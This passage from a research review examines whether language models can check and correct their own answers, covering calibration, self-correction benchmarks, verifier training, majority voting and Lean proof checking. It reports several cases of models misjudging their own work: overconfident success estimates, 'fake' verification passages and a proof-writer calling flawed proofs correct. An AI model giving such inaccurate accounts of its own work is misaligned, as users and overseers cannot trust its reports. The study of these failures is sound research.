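These results are similar, although Jain calls a recovery of 36% a cliff and Kwok and colleagues present recoveries of 38% and 25% as a success. In each case the checker was useful but missed most of what a perfect checker would have found. The gain on SWE-bench is smaller than it looks, because one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% by itself, only 1.4 points (seven of 500 tasks) below the score with the checker.

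Gemini 2.5 Flash was judging other models, so these results don't show that a model can verify its own work. They are, however, evidence against a general rule that a checker must be at least as strong as the generator. A likely reason the weaker model could help here is that it saw the whole record of each attempt, including error messages and command output. One of the three aspects it graded was whether the logs showed signs of failure. It could therefore use evidence from outside the generating model, while a checker of AIME solutions has only the argument to go on.

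A checker's comments may also help a model write a better answer. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a method that uses these comments to produce new candidate answers before the final choice. Across two models and eight tests, it beat choosing from the original candidates in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three. On programming problems where all five original candidates were wrong, so choosing among them could not help, the method found a correct solution 15% of the time with a Gemma model and 3% with a Qwen model.

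### Which errors get through

How much a check helps depends partly on which model made the mistake. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. When checking mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

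The formula from Game of 24 shows that a check helps much less when it rejects fewer wrong answers. Suppose half of the answers are right and the checker accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 74% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 24 points. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, 52% of the answers it accepts are right, a gain of 2 points.

A problem's difficulty mainly affects whether a checker recognises right answers. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. Checking then loses its advantage over solving, because the checker is doing the whole task again. On hard problems the checkers' own solutions are often wrong, so they reject correct work. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. A stronger checker barely helped on the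 hardest problems. Apart from GPT-4o, the models tested had at most 72 billion weights, so the pattern may be different for the leading models of late 2026.

A checker can verify some answers without solving the problem again, for example by going through the rows of a finished Sudoku or putting a proposed solution back into an equation. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more on Sudoku, logic problems and mathematics than on questions about science or general knowledge. They listed matrix multiplication among the tasks with no shortcut for checking, although Freivalds' test is one. Presumably the models did not use the test, so it would not have helped them.

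For a question of fact there is usually nothing to recompute, so checking an answer depends on already knowing it. Lu and colleagues conclude that verifying a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as stating it, but Davidson and colleagues found that models can sometimes confirm a fact they can't state. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm a suggested cure before they learned to name it themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to name the cure sooner than the ability to confirm it.

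GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real data. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events that few sources cover, the models could neither recall the right figure nor recognise it. With more coverage they could recognise it but not recall it, and with plenty of coverage they could do both.

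The two findings are compatible. A model that recognises a cure but can't recall it is useful to someone who already suspects the right answer. It is less useful for checking its own attempts, because the right answer is unlikely to be among them.

Recognition can also fail when a fact changes. When Davidson and colleagues changed one of the invented facts and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Real texts seldom include a note that an older statement no longer holds, so a model might correctly name a company's current chief executive and also approve a draft that names the previous one.

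### Does a model know when it is likely to fail?

A model that can't identify which of its answers are wrong might still be able to estimate roughly how likely it is to be wrong. Calibration is whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average. Discrimination is whether its confidence is higher for successes than for failures. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out its errors.

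Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

The researchers then offered the models nine contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for a completed task and cost $1 for a failure. The researchers chose tasks so that a model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts after seeing its failures as before, and made about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. It had some ability to do this from the start, but could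 use it only once it became more cautious. The models' decisions were broadly sensible given their own estimates of success, so the problem was that the estimates were wrong.

Doing some of the work does not always help a model judge its chances of success. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chances again after every action on longer software tasks. Only four were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after their first action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

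A model's stated confidence might also imitate how people talk about confidence. To avoid relying on it, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models play a game in which they could answer a question or hand it to a teammate whose record they had seen. The team's goal was to get as many right answers as possible, so a model should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong.

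Many models did this to some extent. After allowing for outward signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, the correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it had previously got the question right was at most 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation in its decisions. The decision correlated more strongly with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, at almost 0.5 for the best model. The models therefore seem to have an internal signal of uncertainty and to make some use of it. But the signal is a mediocre guide, since the probability a model assigned to its answer distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

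Some models also tended not to delegate, even to a teammate who had got everything right. Ackerman suspects that this tendency comes from post-training. If so, a model's behaviour may understate how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Newer models generally did better, though the study included none released after August 2025.

Training can considerably improve a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by rewarding it for stating a confidence at each step that matched whether the whole attempt later succeeded. In three simulated environments, including an online shop, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, an ability that lets an agent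 ask for help before it starts. Telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which an agent must do to choose the right solution out of eight, remained harder.

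## Why do models overlook their own mistakes, and can training cure it?

A model can miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it does not check for mistakes at all. A short prompt or a little extra training might get a model to check, but neither can supply missing knowledge. Older models often failed to check. Training has largely given reasoning models the habit of checking, so the mistakes left in their finished work are mostly ones that their checking did not catch.

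### The same mistake in two places

To separate the two causes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake into either the model's own response or the user's message. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the mistake is the sentence "The answer is 3." When the model had to continue a response that opened with this sentence, it ended the response without correcting it, but when the sentence was in the user's message, the model objected that the answer was 2.

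The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted an error, and 448 solutions to harder problems with genuine errors by a language model. If A(own) and A(user) are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the mistake, then

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user).

A blind spot of 0% means that where the mistake appears makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from a mistake in its own response. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake in the model's response.

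| Problems | Mistake in the user's message | Mistake in the model's response | Mistake in the model's response, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct most of these mistakes. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the mistakes in its own response, while Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched off, recovered from 0.4%. The models that Tsui tested on logic and object-tracking problems had an average blind spot of 62.8% on them. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4% on the main benchmark.

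Tsui acknowledges that the design can't show whether models overlook errors because the errors are their own or because of where they appear in the conversation. The models weren't asked to review anything, and after "The answer is 3." the likeliest continuation may just be the end of the response, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one, as GPT-3.5 often did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work.

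### Mistakes that the models made themselves

To test the mistakes models make in ordinary use, rather than ones supplied by a researcher, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of mistakes.

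This check can't produce a blind spot percentage to compare with 64.5%, because it includes only mistakes that the model had failed to correct, which makes A(own) zero by construction. Tsui concludes that in at least 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, the model had the knowledge to catch its mistake but didn't use it. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because a model that answers again can be right without having noticed the mistake, as Claude 3 Haiku apparently was in Li's experiment.

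The other 90% or so are ambiguous. The model may have had the knowledge but failed to use it in either position, or it may not have been able to solve the problem at all. When Tsui left out the two hardest sets of problems, the share of corrected mistakes rose from 6–10% to 10–13%. The rise is consistent with many of the uncorrected mistakes coming from problems the model could not solve, though the samples are small.

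A model can't supply knowledge it lacks by reviewing its answer. If it has learned the wrong birthday for someone, it will probably give the same date when it checks, whether the date is in its own response, a user's message or a new conversation. The 64.5% therefore measures how much an error's position can matter when the model is able to solve the problem, not the share of mistakes that models overlook in practice.

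### Training text with few corrections

Tsui suggests that models seldom correct themselves because post-training examples rarely show self-correction. People who write or choose these examples prefer polished answers to ones that start badly and then recover. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hold on" in several public collections. In five collections of ordinary answers, the median example had none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models write much more, which presumably explains some of the difference, and "but" doesn't always introduce a correction.

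An experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer before and after this training.

| Problems | Mistake in the user's message, before | After | Mistake in the model's response, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
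| Trivial questions | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| School mathematics | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% |

The blind spot shrank by 76%. A small part of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting users on two of the three sets, which doesn't make it any better at correcting itself. But the gains in the last two columns are large. A few thousand examples, mostly on other subjects, can't have taught the model much arithmetic, so it probably learned a general habit of going back over what it had written.

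Tsui also found signs of the effect inside two small models, whose internal activity differed depending on whether the same mistake was in their own response or in the user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for a user's mistake raised its success rate on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

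### Standing by an earlier answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute overlooked mistakes to a model's commitment to what it has already written. In one of their three sets of questions, they gave GPT-4 a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. The right answer was always no. When GPT-4 said yes, it had to produce a route, and one of its routes included a flight from city K to city G that was not in the list. Given the same list in a new session, GPT-4 said there was no such flight.

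Across the three sets, GPT-4 began about 96% of its responses with "Yes" or "No". A single pass through the model may not be enough to follow a chain of flights, so the first word was often little more than a guess, which GPT-4 then justified in the rest of the response. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step and was still wrong, about 95% of its responses included at least one false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. Sampling tokens more randomly didn't help.

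This explanation fits with Tsui's. If training text rarely contains reversals, a model that has wrongly answered "Yes" is likely to go on arguing for yes. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which an apology and the right solution follow a wrong one, which is close to what Tsui later did.

False claims also tend to follow one another in longer answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write long factual answers and checked each claim. For the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion weights, about 74% of claims were unsupported when they followed a supported claim and about 80% when they followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. For the 8-billion model, the rates were about 29% and 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

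Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading, because on one test the larger model got worse faster but was still far more accurate at the end. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rose by 153% over the course of an answer, from 11.1% to about 28%, while the smallest model's rose by 14%, from 63.0% to about 72%. Some of the clustering of unsupported claims may also come from the subject, since a model that doesn't know where a minor official was born probably doesn't know where that person studied either. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but a single answer can still have easy and hard parts.

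Chakrabarti also found that the models' uncertainty about the next token jumped at the start of a false claim but halved within a single token. Chakrabarti then tried a common method of detecting hallucinations, which samples several versions of a claim and measures how much their meanings differ. In four Qwen3 models, this signal was 28% to 34% weaker for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. These later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones, so a model that checked only where its uncertainty was high would miss many of them.

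### Reviewing in a fresh session

Models may also overlook their mistakes because they are biased towards their own output. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, cites a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models rated their own text above comparable text from other sources. Such a bias could explain Lu and colleagues' finding that models benefit least from checking their own answers, but so could gaps in the models' knowledge.

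Song tested whether a model reviews its work better in a fresh session than in the conversation that produced it. In a fresh session, there is no earlier reasoning to influence the review, and the model isn't told that it wrote the text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (Python functions, technical documents and scripts for talks), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over the pieces.

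| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review was only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Song first reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, then narrowed the claim after finding that the original result came from the first of three runs and that the records of another run were unreliable.

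Even the remaining result is hard to interpret. Claude reviewed in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the others, which may have affected both the reviews and the scoring. The planted errors also weren't the model's own, and if Claude reported a genuine mistake in its original text, the scoring counted it as a false alarm. The result is therefore weak evidence that the old conversation makes reviews worse. It is hardly evidence about self-preference, because a model that favours its own style of writing could do so just as well in a new session.

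Song's paper went through this kind of review. One new session found 15 errors in the draft but missed that seven of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names. Another session, which concentrated on the references, found the incorrect names. Telling a reviewer what to look for may matter as much as removing the history.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Correcting an answer known to be wrong still requires finding the faulty step, which the models Tyen and colleagues tested often failed to do. Samanta and colleagues made this easier by changing how a model writes its solution. Their software prompts the model for one step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction, and numbers the steps. If the answer fails a check, the model identifies the first faulty step. The software then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining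 steps.

Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion weights, on questions in mathematics, science and common sense. When they used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, the method achieved what they call a self-correction lift of 15% to 31%, depending on the model. It corrected 34% more wrong solutions than a version of the same procedure that used an ordinary chain of thought and required the model to quote the faulty passage.

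The numbered steps helped because the models cut in a better place. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of cuts removed the first mistake, compared with 17% to 67% for ordinary chains of thought. A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed if no mistake remained in the text before it. (Samanta and colleagues identified the first mistake by consulting three Claude models, which all agreed only 68% of the time, so these figures are approximate.)

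Without the answer key, the models had to decide for themselves which answers to revise. They flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and left 74.9% of right ones alone. Overall, they corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. If a is the share of right answers at the start, accuracy changes by

0.108 × (1 − a) − 0.039 × a.

This is positive only if a is below about 73%. At those rates, a model that started at 50% would gain about 3.5 points, while one that started at 90% would lose about 2.4. A stronger model would presumably correct more of its wrong answers and spoil fewer of its right ones, but because most of its answers are already right, it has to be much better at judging them to benefit.

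Some models gained more from the method than others. For OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, whose verdicts were the most reliable, passing on the model's reasons for rejecting an answer nearly doubled the improvement. Samanta and colleagues still consider self-verification the bottleneck and recommend training models to check their own answers.

### Rewarding a model for checking

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded accurate checking instead. Each round of their training has four steps:

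1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 problems, and a program marks them against an answer key.
2. Software discards unusable answers and any problem on which all eight answers are wrong, then selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a variety of problems.
3. The model sees a problem with one of these answers, works through it and judges whether the answer is right.
4. The judgement earns a reward if it agrees with the program's mark.

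The equal numbers matter because a model that gets 90% of the problems wrong could otherwise earn 90% of the reward by rejecting everything.

Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way and trained copies of them in the usual way, to solve problems. They then had each model judge another model's solutions and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Right judgements, before | After training to solve | After training to check | Problems solved, after training to solve | After training to check |
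|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The smallest model initially judged answers less accurately than chance, and training it to solve problems hardly changed that. Training it to check answers made it a much better judge and slightly better at solving problems than the copy trained to solve them. Chen and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, in which practice at checking improves solving but not the reverse. A likely reason is that a model often has to solve a problem to judge an answer to it, as Zhou and colleagues observed, so training to check includes practice at solving.

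The asymmetry nearly disappears in the largest model, though, where both kinds of training improved judgement by four to five points. Only three sizes were tested, all tiny by 2026 standards, so we can't tell whether the asymmetry would return in a larger model.

Training to check also shortened the solutions. The 7-billion model used about a quarter as many tokens as its copy, an average of 1,152 instead of 4,458. Chen and colleagues think that it wrote less "fake" verification, passages that look like a check but have little effect on the final answer. The shorter solutions may have hurt its accuracy on the hardest problems, since it solved only 11.7% of those from AIME 2025, while its copy solved 18.1%. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better overall, raising the average score to 40.3%, with 17.7% on AIME 2025.

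A model that is better at judging answers should also be better at choosing among its own. Combining the 1.5-billion-parameter model's judgements with a majority vote raised its accuracy by between 0 and 3.4 percentage points on four tests. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to one extra problem out of 30.

### Rewarding an honest assessment

A program can check a final number against an answer key, but it can't mark a proof written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to mark proofs and used its marks to train a second model to write them. The second model also has to mark its own proofs. Before this training, it tended to call them correct even when the marking model easily found flaws.

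Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The marking model, or verifier, had to list the problems in a proof and give a score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was its own.

Under this reward, a verifier can receive full marks for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if the flaws it lists aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and these quality figures, part of the improvement may come from the verifier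 learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof followed by its own analysis and score. Provided that it followed the required format, its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its analysis).

The verifier scores the proof and rates the quality of the analysis. The accuracy of the model's own score is again 1 − |s′ − s|. The table shows the reward when the analysis receives full marks for quality.

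| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns 0.24 if it reports that its proof has failed, and nothing if it presents the same proof as correct. Its best strategy is to find and repair the flaws before finishing.

The reward doesn't require much caution, however. Suppose a proof has a probability q of deserving a 1 and otherwise deserves a 0. Claiming a 1 earns the model an average of 0.24q for its self-assessment, and claiming a 0 earns it 0.24(1 − q). Leaving aside the quality of the analysis, the model should call the proof correct whenever q is above 50%. Someone who needs to be 95% sure would want a stricter rule, like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers.

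As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new examples. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues produced these without human marking. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and a low score counted only if enough of the analyses supporting it passed further checks. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof scored 1.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The model did all the checking itself before mathematicians graded the proofs. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

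This is the clearest evidence that training can make a model a useful judge of its own work. The scores also depend on thousands of attempts and analyses, so they don't show how much the honest assessment contributed. The model also learned to judge with human help, from proofs that mathematicians had scored.

### Do reasoning models still have the blind spot?

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. A negative blind spot means that a model recovered more often from a mistake in its own response than from one in the user's message. The Qwen3 models are useful for comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. The figures below are average success rates when the mistake was in the model's own response.

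| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, but with "Wait" | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (without reasoning) and R1 (with) | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

A single word closed most of the gap. Much of the reasoning models' advantage on this test therefore comes from starting to check at all. Their training encourages this, and several of them often began their continuation with "Wait" unprompted.

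The reasoning models in this comparison date from 2025, so the results can't be applied directly to the leading models of late 2026. Other evidence from 2025 is consistent with these results, since reasoning training also removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment.

Lu and colleagues found that reasoning models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed over many of its own correct solutions to competition problems. These results are compatible with Tsui's because the tests use different mistakes. Tsui inserted mistakes that the model had never examined, and many were easy to see. The mistakes in a reasoning model's finished answer are ones that its own checks have already missed.

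### Work without an answer key

The habit of checking seems to carry over between subjects. Tsui's extra training used almost no mathematics but helped with most models' weakest point, their own mistakes in mathematics. The experiments give little evidence on whether skill at judging also carries over. Chen and colleagues trained and tested only on mathematics, leaving planning and work with images untested, and Samanta and colleagues left out open-ended tasks. DeepSeekMath-V2 goes a step further by judging proofs, which have no final number to look up, but mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid. People agree much less about whether a research plan is sensible or a talk suits its audience, so a reward for judging such work would be less reliable.

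The limited evidence on such work is discouraging. In Song's experiment, the best F1 score under any of the four conditions was 40.7% for code, 24.5% for documents and 22.1% for scripts. No kind of review found more than half of the planted factual errors, or more than 18% of the errors about whether something would work in its intended setting. Claude Opus 4.6 is not the newest model, but Epoch AI observed in November that models preferred their own output, which suggests that newer models are not reliable judges of such work either.

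## How far can outside checks make up for unreliable models?

A model that is poor at checking its own work can still be useful if something else checks it. Usually, the model proposes an answer and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again, often with a note on what was wrong, until the checker accepts an answer or the process reaches a set limit.

Kambhampati and colleagues set out an early version in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In their design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. "Hard" critics test whether the plan would work, for example whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style. Software adds their objections to the next prompt. The system accepts a plan only if it satisfies every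 hard critic, so the output is as trustworthy as those critics, however bad the model is. But if nobody has written a critic for some rule, a plan that breaks it can still get through. In the flight example, a program that only recomputes the totals would not detect an out-of-date price list.

### What false acceptances cost

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try, the tries are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. In the other 11% of cases the user gets no answer, which is better than a wrong one.

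Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also a share b of the wrong ones. The loop stops at the first accepted answer, so the user ends up with a right answer with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8b) × (1 − (0.8(1 − b))¹⁰).

| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 1% | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 69% | 28% | 4% |
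| 50% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

A checker that catches nine wrong answers in ten sounds good, yet more than a quarter of the results are wrong. Extra tries hardly help, since even an unlimited number would give only 71% right results. Harder tasks need a stricter checker. If each try has a 2% chance of success, a checker that accepts just 1% of wrong answers will still end up approving a wrong one about a third of the time. (The example leaves out the opposite mistake, rejecting right answers, which is how a weak checker can leave a model worse off than no checker at all.)

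The assumption that tries are independent is also optimistic. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 solved 16% of the graph-colouring problems when it gave one answer to each. At that rate, fifteen independent tries per problem would have solved 93%, but GPT-4 solved only 40% with fifteen tries and a perfect checker. Some problems were evidently much harder for it than others, and a checker can't select a right answer that the model never writes.

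### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving the model a very small part of the task on each try. It tested this on Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in Apple's study had failed at around eight disks. Its system, MAKER, got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

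MAKER replaces one long answer with more than a million short ones. For each move, software sends the model a fresh prompt with the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The prompt leaves out any moves before the previous one, so a growing record of the model's own output can't interfere with its answers. In tests of single steps, the error rate hardly changed as the number of disks increased, which suggests that much of the difficulty in Apple's experiments came from having to write all the moves in one long text.

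The software samples several answers to each step and counts identical ones. An answer wins as soon as it has k more votes than any other, so with k = 3 a step can end 3–0 or 4–1 but not 3–1. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, and the right answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a task of s steps, the chance that every step is right is

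(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Errors per answer | k = 1 (no voting) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Without voting, an error rate of one in a thousand makes success practically impossible, but a lead of three votes makes it almost certain. For a target success rate t, the smallest sufficient k is

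k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

With t = 95% and p = 99.9%, this gives 2.4, so k must be 3, the value used in the actual run. The same k would be enough for about 50 million steps.

The software also discards suspect answers before counting votes. In the full run, these were answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about once in a thousand. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Before this filtering, such steps were far more common than they would have been if errors were independent.

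If c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that survive this filter, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1)).

With p and v close to 1, this comes to about three answers per move, or a little over three million in all. Because k grows only with the logarithm of s, a task twice as long takes little more than twice as much computation. Asking the model for several moves per answer takes much more, because whole sequences then have to match. With m moves per answer, the computation rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), which is about 23,000 for p = 99% and m = 1,000.

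MAKER depends on someone knowing how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to test execution alone, and they point out that a program could solve the puzzle. Few projects consist of a million similar steps that each need only a short description of the current state. The researchers also tried having agents work out for themselves how to split up the multiplication of long numbers, but they describe those results only as promising.

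The method also depends on samples not sharing the same errors. The software compares votes from one model with each other, not with the rules of the puzzle. If the model prefers the same wrong move more than half the time at even one step, extra votes make failure more likely. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. That is good evidence that shared errors were uncommon, but the sample covered only about 1% of the puzzle and could easily have missed a few bad steps. In the full run, one step took 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won.

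### What Lean guarantees

Mathematicians can check proofs without relying on votes by using Lean, a language introduced in 2013. People or models can write definitions, theorems and proofs in it that a computer can check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally check every result they rely on. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in the talk *Lean* (2026) that the checking relies on a small trusted core called the kernel, and that other programs can check exported proofs independently.

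Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way however the model found it. If one inference doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, and the model can try again. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a product in which a model translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. Sikka and Sikka expect a checking agent to fail because it has the same limit on computation as the agent that did the work, but Lean is an ordinary program that can run for as long as the proof requires.

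The proofs can be very long. Anthropic had its Claude models formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took eleven days. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. The result ran to 13 million lines, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

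A successful check means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel itself has a bug. (It has had one, but an error there is a much less likely explanation for a wrong result than an error in an unchecked proof.) The check does not establish that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

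for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm because no proof of the statement could pass. A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

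Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This can be a small job. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026), a mathematician who started using Lean in 2025, recounts that he took about ten hours of classes and could later check with confidence that models had formalised his papers correctly. But the definitions needed for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom formalised, fill about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that nobody was known to have checked all the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

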